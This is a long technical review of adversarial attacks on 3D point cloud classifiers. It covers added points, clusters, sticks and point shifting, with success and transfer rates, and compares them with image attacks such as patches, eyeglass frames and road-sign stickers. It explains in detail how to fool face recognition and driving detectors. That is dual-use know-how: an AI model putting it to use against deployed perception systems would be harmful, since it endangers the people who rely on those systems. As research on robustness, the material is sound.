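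Scattered points succeeded in all 2,250 attempts, whichever distance the search minimised. With the Hausdorff distance, the average result was a squared distance of 0.0105, whose square root is about 0.10 units. On a 30-centimetre bottle, where one unit is about 15 centimetres, the farthest added point would typically be 1.5 centimetres off the surface. The largest gap plotted was 0.18 units (nearly 3 centimetres on the bottle) with the Hausdorff distance and 0.42 units (just over 6 centimetres) with the Chamfer distance.

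A perfect score is less surprising given that the search only penalizes distant points or large numbers of them, rather than forbidding them. If the search fails on a particular chair, lowering λ reduces the penalty, so the search can add more points or place them farther away.

Clusters and airplanes have less freedom, and their success rate depends heavily on how many are added. The table shows the success rate over all attempts and for the hardest pair of categories.

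| Number added | Clusters, all attempts | Clusters, hardest pair | Mean cluster width | Airplanes, all attempts | Airplanes, hardest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 4% | 0.54 | 54.6% | 8% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 64% | 0.31 | 93.8% | 20% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 80% | 0.18 | 97.3% | 56% |

Success rates are much lower than average for the hardest pairs of object type and target label. Adding one cluster worked in only 1 of 25 attempts (4%) on its hardest pair, and even adding three airplanes worked in only 14 of 25 on its hardest pair. An attacker who needs a particular wrong label for a particular kind of object can't assume that the average applies.

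### Why a single cluster had to be large

When a single cluster was added, its mean width was 0.54 units, or about 8 centimetres at the scale of the 30-centimetre bottle. When three were added, each was about 2.7 centimetres wide. This is probably because each PointNet feature responds to its own region, so a small cluster affects only the features near it. A single cluster must spread across enough regions to raise the vase score above all the other scores, while three clusters can each cover a different part of the space.

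The numbers fit this explanation fairly well. Multiplying the mean width by the number of clusters gives 0.54, 0.62 and 0.55, so the total spread hardly changes when the attacker divides it among more clusters. Xiang and colleagues don't make this calculation, and width is only a rough measure of the region a cluster reaches.

The clusters were meant to look like balls attached to the object, but the measured distances suggest that a typical cluster floated beside it. For a single cluster, the average squared distance from the object was 0.1374, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.37 units, or 5 to 6 centimetres on the bottle.

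The airplanes' shapes show a similar pattern. With one airplane, the recorded change of shape works out to about 0.07 units per point, a noticeable distortion in an airplane at most 0.6 units long. With three airplanes, it was below 0.003 units per point. Three nearly undistorted airplanes in well-chosen places succeeded far more often than one that the optimiser had distorted considerably, so placement seems to have mattered more than the details of the shape.

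### Trying the same additions on other classifiers

To measure transfer, Xiang and colleagues fed four other networks the inputs they had made against one PointNet. The four were PointNet++, DGCNN, a PointNet trained with extra variations of the data, and a PointNet retrained from different random starting weights.

As targeted attacks, the inputs hardly ever worked. The table therefore counts any wrong answer.

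| Classifier | Scattered points (Hausdorff) | Scattered points (Chamfer) | Three clusters | Three airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 8.9% | 3.6% | 8.9% | 9.6% |
| DGCNN | 6.8% | 7.4% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| PointNet, extra data variations | 4.0% | 5.7% | 46.5% | 34.5% |
| PointNet, different starting weights | 7.4% | 7.8% | 48.3% | 39.2% |

Some of these wrong answers may have nothing to do with the attack. Mukhaimar and colleagues list accuracies that imply PointNet++ mislabels about 8% of unaltered ModelNet40 objects and DGCNN slightly fewer. The objects here come from the ten largest categories, which may be easier than average, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a transfer rate of 8.9% against PointNet++ could be mostly ordinary error. The same doubt applies to every result for scattered points in the table, but not to the clusters that fooled a retrained PointNet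 in 48.3% of cases.

Scattered points probably exploit the exact decision boundaries of one trained network, which shift with retraining. Clusters start where the target category has its distinctive geometry, and another PointNet trained on the same data is likely to respond to the same geometry in the same places. PointNet++ and DGCNN may not, because they process neighbouring points together. Xiang and colleagues suggest only that something particular to 3D networks may be responsible.

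An attacker without access to the model therefore mainly needs to know the type of network and its training data. If both match the substitute model, adding three clusters causes some wrong answer about half the time. If the network is of another type, the rate drops to between 9% and 17%, part of which is ordinary error, and the attacker has almost no control over which wrong label the network gives. The method would therefore help very little if someone needed a chair labelled "toilet", but it would be more useful if they could submit many versions and any label other than "chair" would do.

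Transfer rates could be higher than these, because this attack wasn't designed to transfer. Once the target category leads, the search stops trying to widen the lead and shrinks the addition as far as it can. The result only just fools the substitute, so a small difference in another network can make it fail. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a later attack that shifts points. Its formula has an optional margin, which makes the search continue until the wrong category leads by a set amount. Such a margin might improve the transfer of additions too, but Xiang and colleagues didn't try one.

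Transferring an attack from one network to another has remained difficult since the early networks. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) observes that attacks which shift points often follow the substitute model's gradients so closely that they generalise poorly to unfamiliar architectures. Additions found by the same kind of gradient search also depend on the substitute's gradients.

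### Sticks that grow from the surface

In *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds*, Liu, Yu and Su (2019) consider separate clusters unrealistic when the classifier expects a single object, and require every addition to start on the object's surface. They add "adversarial sticks", which are straight lines of points that project from the surface.

Choosing the best root, direction and length for each stick directly is awkward, because the step that places points along a stick has no usable gradient. The researchers take a shortcut:

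1. Find the 100 points whose movement would affect the classifier's error most.
2. Move only those points so as to increase the error, with a penalty on distance. No coordinate may change by more than half a unit.
3. Reconstruct the object's surface as a mesh, and join each moved point to the nearest place on it with a straight line.
4. Put points along the lines.

Liu and colleagues move some of the object's original points onto the sticks to keep the total point count at 1,024. This breaks the strict rule that every original point must remain, though the result resembles a fresh sample from a mesh with sticks attached.

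They attacked more than 2,000 ModelNet40 objects that the networks had labelled correctly. The attack was white-box and, because it was untargeted, had an easier goal than the attacks of Xiang and colleagues. They then tried three ways of removing points from the attacked clouds before classifying them again: removing 200 points at random, removing points unusually far from their neighbours, and removing the 200 points with the most influence on the output.

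| Classifier | Nothing removed | Random points removed | Outliers removed | Influential points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 93.8% | 93.2% | 86.8% | 89.5% |
| PointNet++ | 85.4% | 83.4% | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| DGCNN | 83.2% | 84.3% | 66.9% | 81.3% |

Outlier removal only slightly reduced the success rate of the stick attack, whereas an attack in the same paper that shifts points without joining them to anything fell from 100% to 49.3% on PointNet. A point on a stick has neighbours along the stick, so the filter doesn't treat it as an outlier. Some of the remaining successes are due to the filter itself, which made PointNet mislabel 5.6% of objects even without an attack.

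A bottle with 100 sticks is still a complete object in one piece, but it looks suspicious. On the 30-centimetre bottle, the limit of half a unit allows a stick to reach more than 7 centimetres. Liu and colleagues accept this. They expect a trade-off between making an attack hard to notice and making it survive filtering, and they place the sticks at the visible end.

### Strict limits on number and distance

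In the attacks described so far, the search can use more points or place them farther out when an object is difficult to attack. In *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications*, Arya, Naderi and Kasaei (2021) replaced the penalties on point count and distance with fixed limits. Their attack may add at most n points, each within a distance ε of the nearest original point, and it leaves all the original points in place.

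Neighbouring points in the point clouds were about 0.05 units apart on average. With ε = 0.05, an added point is therefore no farther from the object than neighbouring points typically are from each other. On the 30-centimetre bottle, 0.05 units is less than a centimetre.

Confining added points to a thin layer around the surface makes the search harder, because a point easily gets stuck in a mediocre position. Arya and colleagues therefore start with large steps, which carry points across the surface to new areas, and later use smaller ones, which let them settle. The added points begin on the most influential original points. At each step, they move in the direction that increases the classifier's error. A point with a gradient of zero moves in a random direction so that it isn't stranded, and any point that leaves the permitted layer returns to its edge.

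The table gives untargeted, white-box success rates on ModelNet40. The last column comes from the same paper, in which Arya and colleagues reran the stick attack under equal limits, adding points without moving any of the original ones.

| Limits | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | Sticks, on PointNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points within 0.05 | 36.5% | 21.0% | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| 100 points within 0.05 | 77.6% | 52.5% | 29.3% | 17.8% |
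| 25 points within 0.1 | 88.5% | 56.5% | 28.7% | 17.1% |
| 100 points within 0.1 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 60.0% | 33.9% |

The sticks' success rate fell from 93.8% in their original form to 33.9% or less here, so much of their success came from being allowed to extend outward and use many points. The newer attack also depends heavily on its limits. Against PointNet at a distance of 0.05, it succeeded in 36.5% of attempts with 25 points, 59.5% with 50, 77.6% with 100, 88.4% with 200 and 93.9% with 400. Added points therefore fool PointNet "almost always" only when the limits are generous.

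DGCNN was the hardest of the three to fool at every setting. It had done worse than PointNet on random outliers when both used the same pooling, so resistance to random outliers doesn't predict resistance to additions found by deliberate search.

Staying close to the surface also helps against filters, but only to a limited extent. After outlier removal, the attack with 100 points fooled PointNet in 31.8% of attempts when ε was 0.05 but in only 9.5% when ε was 0.1, although the wider limit had worked better without a filter. When the defender instead removed the 200 most influential points, the attack succeeded in at most 8.5% of attempts, compared with up to 13.7% for the sticks. Arya and colleagues explain that a stick's most influential point is usually its tip, and when the tip is removed, the next point along takes its place.

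They also ran the attack on PointNet with ScanObjectNN, a collection of scanned indoor objects. Under the tightest limits (25 points within 0.05), it succeeded more often there, at a rate of 59.0%. The additions were still digital, inserted into the point clouds after scanning.

### Additions in 2025 and 2026

All of these experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and attack networks published between 2016 and 2018. Researchers have since focused on other approaches. Chen and colleagues describe adding points as one of the early approaches, and say later work has mainly tried to make changes imperceptible. *APC* (2026), a paper on defending point cloud classifiers, describes shifting points as more widely explored than adding or dropping them.

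In recent papers, "adding" points can include moving the original ones. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model*, say that their method adds adversarial points to clean examples, and report black-box success rates of 86% on PointNet++, 87% on CurveNet and 86% on PointConv, far above the transfer rates for added clusters. But the method passes the whole cloud through a generative model, then measures the error between each original point and its counterpart in the output, which makes sense only if the original points move. The result is therefore evidence that black-box attacks on point clouds can work well, but it doesn't show that adding points alone can.

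Researchers still use the older additions as standard tests. *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (2025) includes two point-adding attacks, one using the Chamfer distance and one using the Hausdorff distance. A baseline model without the paper's defence labelled 70.99% of unaltered ModelNet40 objects correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0.04% under the first attack and 0.00% under the second. An undefended model is therefore not safer from scattered points just because it is more recent.

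Driving researchers have also used initialize-and-shift, though their programs must locate cars in a laser scan instead of naming one object. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) added 300 points to scans from a driving simulator by copying the 300 most influential points and letting each copy move up to half a metre. The detector, SECOND, kept 78.46% of its normal score for locating objects, and 77.09% when the copies could move up to a full metre.

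Shifting the existing points by up to 10 centimetres left the detector with 73.20% of its score, and Anagnostopoulos and colleagues conclude that changing an object's own geometry does more harm than adding to it. But their shifting attack could move every point in the scan, while their adding attack could add only 300, so the difference in harm reflects those limits more than the methods. The modest damage also suggests that success rates from single, centred ModelNet40 objects don't carry over to whole scenes.

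An attacker who has no access to gradients and doesn't want to rely on transfer can query the classifier repeatedly. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework for testing laser-based driving systems, includes both a white-box attack that adds 300 points and a query-based attack that adds 20. The query-based attack places its points within half a metre of the box around a target object and improves their positions with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the more effective sets of points and varies them to produce new ones. It needs only the detector's outputs and may use up to 1,000 queries per object. Limiting or monitoring repeated submissions would make such a search slower or easier to notice, whereas a transfer attack needs only one submission.

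## How does this differ from attacks on image classifiers?

An image classifier takes a fixed-size grid of pixels, so an attacker can change the pixels but can't add more. Someone attacking a shape-based classifier can also leave all the original data in place and add new geometry. The two kinds of attack otherwise have a lot in common. Image attacks came first, and the earliest ones already balanced the classifier's error against the size of the change, as the search for added geometry does.

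### Small changes to every pixel

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. In some photographs the change was too small for a person to see. Networks with a different design, or trained on different pictures, often misclassified the same altered images.

Their search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

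x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the network's error. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one number per pixel, which is positive if brightening that pixel would increase the error and negative if darkening it would. The method keeps only the sign of each number, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient becomes brighter or darker by the same small amount, ε.

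A simple classifier with invented numbers shows why such small steps can be enough. It multiplies each pixel of a 100 × 100 grey picture by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A positive total means "vase" and a negative total means "bottle". Suppose a picture of a bottle has a total of −0.3. The attacker changes every pixel by an ε of 0.007, less than 1% of the range from black (0) to white (1), brightening pixels with a positive weight and darkening those with a negative one. Each change raises the total by 0.007 × 0.01 = 0.00007. Over all 10,000 pixels, the total rises by 0.7, to 0.4, and the answer becomes "vase".

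In general, the total changes by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. In a 32 × 32 pixel picture, the total would change by only 0.07, which is not enough. Choosing the directions at random also fails, because most of the changes cancel out. In the large picture, random changes of the same size would typically shift the total by about 0.007, a hundredth of the deliberate effect.

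Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, which lets each pixel change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. Changes this large are easy to see, although people can still read the digits, so attacks in this family are not always imperceptible.

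One explanation for why deep networks are vulnerable is that they behave much like the simple classifier above. If so, a picture and its attacked version should lie in the same region of inputs, within which the network is exactly linear. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the two lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. The method fools networks whether or not this explanation is correct.

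Many small pixel changes can add up to fool an image classifier, but the effects of points added to a PointNet input don't accumulate this way. Max pooling keeps only the largest value of each feature, so a thousand points that each raise the same feature slightly have no more effect on it than the strongest of them alone. A single added point can still matter because the attacker can put it where the object has no material. The closest 3D equivalent of the pixel attack is to shift every original point slightly instead of adding new ones.

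### A patch for any scene

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues completely replaced part of the picture with a patch whose pixels could be any colour, rather than making small changes.

They also wanted the patch to work in scenes the attacker had never seen. They therefore optimised it over many pictures at once, looking for the patch p that maximises

average over x, l and t of log P(target label | A(p, x, l, t))

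The operation A applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size, to the patch and then pastes it into picture x at location l. The search samples the pictures, locations and transformations at random, so a patch that works only on one background or in one corner scores badly on this average.

In the best-known demonstration, a network called VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When Brown and colleagues put a printed patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Those figures are the network's confidence in two photographs, not success rates. To measure success, they pasted patches of various sizes into 400 random test pictures per size. They did the same with a photograph of a real toaster, which was much less effective than the patch, so the patch wasn't working simply by adding a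 toaster to the picture.

Brown and colleagues think that the patch exploits the way image classifiers learn. A photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network learns to find the most prominent item, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. PointNet has a similar weakness because it also gives its whole input a single label. But in the toy PointNet example, the bottle's own features contributed to the vase score rather than being outweighed by the addition.

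Many people can also print the same patch and use it in many places, whereas Xiang and colleagues ran a separate search for each object and target label to find the geometry to add. Brown and colleagues point out that attackers could share a patch over the internet.

A patch must be larger to reliably fool an unfamiliar classifier. Brown and colleagues made their patches with access to the internals of one or more networks. When they tried a printed patch on a commercial phone app, it had some effect, but only if it filled a significant part of the picture. *PatchCleanser* (2021) describes a later method, PatchAttack, that works without access to the classifier's internals (the black-box setting). It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards.

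People can see a patch but may not be suspicious of it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, calls it "arguably inconspicuous", though it notes that a patch doesn't look like a real object. Brown and colleagues suggest that people might take it for art. They also made a version that resembled a tie-dye peace sign, and it remained largely effective.

### Spectacle frames

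Glasses are a more ordinary thing to see in a picture. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed patterns on paper, stuck them to the front of real frames, and wore the glasses to try to fool face-recognition networks. The printing cost about 22 cents a pair.

The first attempt changed the whole face digitally and succeeded every time, with an average change of only 1.7 brightness levels per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, which would have drowned out such a small change in the real world, so there was a practical reason to use changes a person can see.

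The frames covered about 6.5% of the picture. To find their colours, the researchers took a set of photographs of each wearer and searched for one pattern that would work on all of them. The search penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture poorly, and colours the printer couldn't reproduce.

Three of the researchers wore the eyeglass frames, and each tried to avoid recognition by two networks, one trained on 10 people and the other on 143. This untargeted attack worked in 97% to 100% of photographs in five of the six tests. In the sixth, it failed completely with the normal frames but worked in 80% of photographs with larger frames that covered 10% of the picture. The wearer in that test was the only one of the three who had worn glasses in the training photographs. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him, so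 wearing a pair made it more likely to recognize him.

Impersonating a particular person was less reliable, with success rates from 16% to 100% depending on the wearer and the target. Adding geometry had similarly uneven success across pairs of categories.

All the photographs were taken indoors, from a fixed distance, with the wearers keeping a neutral expression. In a follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues report frames that are less conspicuous and more robust.

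The frames keep an ordinary shape because all of the attack is in their colours. A shape-based classifier doesn't use colour, so an attacker who adds geometry can fool it only through the shape, size and position of the addition. Xiang and colleagues' nearly undistorted airplanes suggest that position alone can account for much of the effect.

### Stickers on a road sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign so that a network would read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They chose road signs partly because an attacker with no access to a car's systems could still alter the signs it relies on. They designed the stickers to resemble graffiti, which is common on signs, and expected people not to be suspicious.

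The researchers first search for the regions of the sign where a sticker would be most effective. They allow changes anywhere on the sign's face but add a penalty that favours changing only a few pixels, so the pixels that change show which regions are most vulnerable. They then repeat the search, restricting changes to those regions and to shapes that resemble graffiti. Like Sharif and colleagues, they penalise unprintable colours and optimise over many photographs, in this case taken from different distances and angles.

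In stationary tests with stickers on the sign, the network gave the chosen wrong answer at all 15 combinations of distance and angle. When the researchers drove toward the sign and checked every tenth frame of the video, the network gave that answer in 84.8% of the checked frames. It classified the sign correctly in every frame when there were no stickers.

These results depended on the researchers cropping each picture by hand to put the sign in the expected position. In a later test with partly random cropping, the network gave the attackers' chosen wrong answer 70% of the time on average, and a wrong answer of any kind 90% of the time. In tests on household objects, one sticker made the Inception-v3 network classify a microwave as a phone in 90% of the pictures, and another made it classify a coffee mug as a cash machine in 71.4%.

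Researchers still use both the patch and the stickers to test classifiers. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) used them alongside newer attacks and found that a multi-sticker variant of the sticker method was the strongest. It applied the attacks digitally, which gives the attacker an advantage because a physical attack would be subject to printing and camera errors.

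### The turtle that kept its shape

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) 3D-printed a turtle that Inception-v3 usually labelled "rifle". The turtle often comes up in discussions of fooling classifiers with 3D objects. Unlike attacks that add geometry, this one changed the colours on the turtle's surface and left its shape alone. A classifier that used only geometry would have received the same input as for an ordinary turtle.

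A coloured pattern that works from the front may fail from the side, or under a different light. Athalye and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over many views during the search, a method they call Expectation Over Transformation. If x is the original colouring, x′ the altered one, and t a randomly chosen way of viewing the object, the search maximises

average over t of [log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ × d(t(x′), t(x))]

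The first term rewards colourings that make the wrong label likely. The second penalises visible differences in colour, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The views vary in distance, rotation, lighting and background. For the printed objects, they also include camera noise and printing errors.

Suppose one colouring gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 from the front but 0.01 from each side, while another gives it 0.6 from all three views. The average logarithm is about −3.07 for the first and −0.51 for the second, so the second scores higher if the colour penalty is equal. Because the logarithm drops steeply as a probability approaches zero, the search tends towards colourings that work reasonably well from every view.

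Out of 100 photographs of the printed turtle from different positions, the network labelled 82 "rifle", gave another wrong answer for 16, and recognised a turtle in 2. For a baseball coloured to look like an espresso, it labelled 59 photographs "espresso", 31 as something else, and 10 correctly. The network labelled the same objects correctly when they had their normal colours.

Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally needs a larger change to the colouring to work across a wider range of views. The method also doesn't guarantee that the attack will work in conditions outside the range the attacker chose.

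Brown and colleagues' patch uses the same averaging, over scenes and positions as well as transformations. This averaging would also help an attacker who adds geometry to a mesh without knowing which points the classifier's software will sample. The attacker could average over many random samples and keep an addition that worked on most of them. An addition optimised for one fixed point cloud could fail when the software samples different points.

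### The attacks side by side

| Attack | What changes | What limits the change | Does a person notice? | What the attacker used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | Potentially every pixel | Amount per pixel, or total size | Often not | The classifier's internals |
| Patch | All pixels in one area | Area of the patch | Yes, but may take it for art | Internals of one or more classifiers, but not the scene |
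| Spectacle frames | Pixels covered by the frames | Area, smoothness and printable colours | Sees patterned glasses | Internals and photographs of the wearer |
| Road-sign stickers | Selected parts of the sign's face | Sticker shape and printable colours | Yes, but may take them for graffiti | Internals and photographs of the sign |
| Printed turtle | Surface colours | Visible colour difference | Sometimes | Internals and a 3D model |
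| Added geometry | Nothing in the original; new points or objects appear | Number, size or distance of additions | Sometimes for scattered points, yes for whole objects | Internals, or a similar classifier |

The last column describes the main experiments rather than strict requirements, since several of these attacks also have black-box versions. Attacks seem to have transferred between networks more easily with images. The first researchers to study image attacks saw different kinds of network make the same mistakes, whereas added clusters seldom fooled networks of a different design. This comparison is rough because the image attacks were tested differently and under different limits.

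Most of these results date from 2013 to 2017, so they are poor evidence of how often small changes or patches would fool current image classifiers or vision-language models, which take pictures and text together. The 2024 traffic-sign tests are more recent but cover only a specialised task. The difference between replacing data and adding it, however, depends on the form of the input, so it applies to both old and new models.

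### Replacing pixels and adding points

The difference is easiest to see in symbols. Let M be a mask that is 1 wherever the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The patched picture is

x′ = (1 − M) × x + M × p

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where M is 1, the original pixel x has no effect on the result. With added geometry, x′ = x ∪ z, so every point of the original cloud x is still in the result.

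A patch on an image replaces existing pixels, whereas an attacker can add points to a point cloud without replacing any. A square patch 50 pixels wide on a 224 × 224 image replaces 2,500 of its 50,176 pixels, or about 5%. Adding 50 points to a cloud of 1,024 brings the total to 1,074 and leaves the original points in place. Someone who knew exactly which points were new could delete them and recover the original cloud, but deleting a patch would leave a hole in the image.

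A patch replaces part of the picture, which may not matter if that part lies outside the object. In the photograph of the banana, the patch lay on the table, and the whole banana was still visible. But nothing in the method prevents a patch from covering the object, and when Brown and colleagues pasted patches at random locations, some would have done so.

Resampling a mesh makes added geometry more like an image patch, because some of the sampled points then fall on the addition instead of the original object. But the lost points are spread thinly and at random over the object's whole surface, while a patch removes everything in one area of the image.

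Putting spectacles on a face or a sticker on a stop sign adds an object to the scene but replaces part of the image data. The sign is still intact under the sticker, but each pixel in a photograph records only the nearest surface, so the photograph captures the sticker instead of the sign beneath it. The classifier has no access to the covered part. A laser scanner has much the same limitation, since it records only surfaces in its line of sight.

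### When the classifier uses pictures of the shape

Some shape-based classifiers work from rendered views, so they lose information in the same way a camera does. The views may leave out parts of the object that are in the 3D file.

Athalye and colleagues' description of rendering helps to explain what changes. For a fixed object seen from a fixed position, they write the rendered picture as

picture = M × x + b

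where x is now the list of surface colours, b is the background, and M (a different M from the mask above) records which part of the surface appears at which pixel. Recolouring the turtle changes x and leaves M alone. Adding an object can change M itself, because pixels that used to show the original surface may now show the addition.

Suppose an upright book, as tall and as wide as a bottle, stands just in front of it. From the front, the book hides the bottle completely. From the side, the book is a thin strip next to the bottle, which is still in full view. From behind, the bottle hides most of the book. The book therefore acts like a very large patch in the first view and like a separate object in the second, and has little effect in the third. Its effect on the final answer depends on which views the classifier uses and how it combines them.

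A classifier that samples points from the surfaces in the same file would still get points from every side of the bottle, including the side behind the book.

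## How does it compare with other attacks on 3D recognition?

Instead of adding points, an attacker can move the ones already in the cloud, which usually changes the object's shape, or remove some of them. Of the three, only adding points always leaves the original object whole.

Naderi and Bajić list 27 popular attacks, classifying 12 as shifting points, nine as adding them, four as removing them, and two as using other transformations. These labels are loose, since one of the nine "adding" attacks deforms the object by pulling points toward a few others chosen as "sinks".

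### Moving points along the gradient

For each point, the gradient is an arrow in the direction that increases the classifier's error fastest, and the arrow is longer where the increase is steeper. Liu and colleagues move all the points along their arrows at once:

x′ = x + ε × g / ‖g‖

Here g is the list of arrows, ‖g‖ is their combined length (the square root of the sum of their squared lengths), and ε is the combined length allowed for the movements. Suppose a cloud has three points with arrows of length 3, 4 and 0. The combined length is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5, so with ε = 0.1 the points move by 0.06, 0.08 and 0.

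Liu and colleagues set ε to 1 for clouds of 1,024 points. If all the points moved equally, each would move about 0.03 units, which is half a centimetre on a 30-centimetre bottle. In practice, points with long arrows move much farther and may end up visibly off the surface. On ModelNet40, a single step fooled PointNet in 58.8% of attempts. Ten steps, with the arrows recalculated at each one, fooled it in 90.1%.

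The researchers also tried to make the movement less visible. When they limited each point's movement to the average gap between neighbouring points, the ten-step attack succeeded in 77.0% of attempts. When they moved each point back onto the triangle it came from, the rate fell to 26.0%, and allowing more movement raised it to only 30–40%.

In this last version, the points slide along the surface without leaving it, so the object keeps its shape and only the density of the points changes. This is an exception to the rule that shifting points damages the object, but the attacker has to control the point cloud itself. Someone who submits a mesh doesn't control it, because the classifier's software samples its own points from the surface.

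The search for shifted points can also overfit to one network. On a subset of 16 distinctive categories, 30.6% of the single-step attacks that fooled PointNet also fooled PointNet++, compared with 14.7% of the ten-step attacks.

### Removing the points that matter most

Deleting a point is harder to optimise with gradients than moving it, because a point can't be partly deleted. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, instead move the point to the centre of the object, where they assume it gives almost no information about the shape. To check this, they compared deleting 100 points with moving the same 100 to the centre. PointNet gave both versions the same label in more than 95% of the pairs.

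They then give each point a saliency score:

score = −(∂L/∂r) × r²

L is the classifier's error and r is the point's distance from the centre. If moving the point inward would increase the error, ∂L/∂r is negative and the score is positive. A point at a distance of 0.8 with ∂L/∂r = −0.5 scores 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32. A point at a distance of 0.2 with ∂L/∂r = −2 scores 2 × 0.04 = 0.08, so the attack would remove the outer point first.

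The attack deletes the five highest-scoring points, recalculates the scores, and repeats. Recalculating matters because a point's importance depends on which others are left. Deleting 200 of 1,024 points this way left PointNet with 44.3% accuracy on ModelNet40, compared with 87.7% for random deletion and 58.1% for the best strategy based on critical points. The feature that makes a point critical may hardly affect the answer, whereas the saliency score directly estimates the point's effect on the answer.

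Some original points have negative scores, and deleting them improves recognition. An effective added point also makes a negative contribution by the paper's definition, because deleting it reduces the error.

The deleted points tend to form clusters, which often match the parts people use to recognise the object. Zheng and colleagues show a bench missing 5% of its points and suggest that it can mislead people too. If so, the classifier's new answer may be reasonable, as with the plant added to a vase, and shouldn't count as a success for the attack.

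A point cloud can be missing points even when the object is whole, as when a scanner has an obstructed view of a chair. Removing geometry from a design file, however, alters the object itself.

### How later attacks hide the movement

Researchers who shift points have mostly tried to make the changes harder to see. Naderi and Bajić describe several ways of restricting the movement:

- Tsai and colleagues penalise large distances between a point and its nearest neighbours, which discourages isolated points.
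- Wen and colleagues penalise changes in local curvature, so that a flat part stays flat and a rounded part stays rounded.
- Huang and colleagues let each point move only within the tangent plane, the flat plane that touches the surface at that point.
- Other attacks move points only along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface.

The curvature at a point is calculated by drawing an arrow of length 1 from the point toward each of its nearest neighbours and measuring how much of each arrow runs along the normal. The curvature is the average of these amounts, ignoring their signs. On a flat tabletop it is zero, because all the neighbours lie in the same plane. Near the table's edge, some neighbours lie below that plane, so the value rises.

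A point that moves in the tangent plane stays close to the surface, even on a curved object. Suppose a bottle has a radius of 0.25 units and a point moves 0.05 units sideways along the tangent. Its new distance from the bottle's axis is √(0.25² + 0.05²), or about 0.255. The point is only 0.005 units off the surface, a tenth of the distance it moved and less than a millimetre on the 30-centimetre bottle. Movement along the normal changes the surface much more directly, so attacks that use it keep the change small or put it where the shape makes it less obvious.

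### HiT-ADV: hiding changes in complex regions

Lou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Hide in Thicket*, argue that such penalties can't eliminate stray points. Each point still moves separately, so a few end up out of place when a classifier is hard to fool. Their attack, HiT-ADV, smoothly deforms whole regions instead. It relies on the idea that people easily notice a dent in a smooth surface but struggle to tell whether an intricate surface has changed. On a chair, it therefore favours deforming the joint between a leg and the seat over the middle of the seat.

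The attack has four steps:

1. Give every point a saliency score, following Zheng and colleagues, and a complexity score. Rescale both to run from 0 to 1 and add them.
2. Divide the object into overlapping neighbourhoods and take the highest-scoring point in each. Keep the best of these as the centres of the deformation.
3. Give each centre a small random movement and spread these movements to the surrounding points.
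4. Adjust the movements, and how far each one spreads, until the classifier gives a wrong answer. Penalties limit the visible change.

The complexity score is the standard deviation of curvature among a point's neighbours, so it measures how much the curvature varies rather than how curved the surface is. For example, the evenly rounded side of a bottle scores lower than the place where the neck joins the body.

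To spread the deformation, HiT-ADV gives each centre a weight at each point:

weight = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance from the point to the centre, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The point moves by the weighted average of the centres' movements. Suppose one centre moves outward by 0.04 and another moves inward by 0.02, both with σ = 0.2. For a point 0.1 from the first and 0.3 from the second, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.32. The point moves outward by (0.88 × 0.04 − 0.32 × 0.02) / (0.88 + 0.32), or about 0.024. Nearby points have similar weights and move by similar amounts, so the surface stays smooth.

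A point far from every centre has tiny weights, but the formula divides them by their equally tiny total, so the point still moves by the full amount. As printed, the formula therefore deforms the whole object, not just the complex regions. One penalty favours a smaller σ at complex centres and a larger one at smooth centres, which puts the sharper changes where the shape is already intricate.

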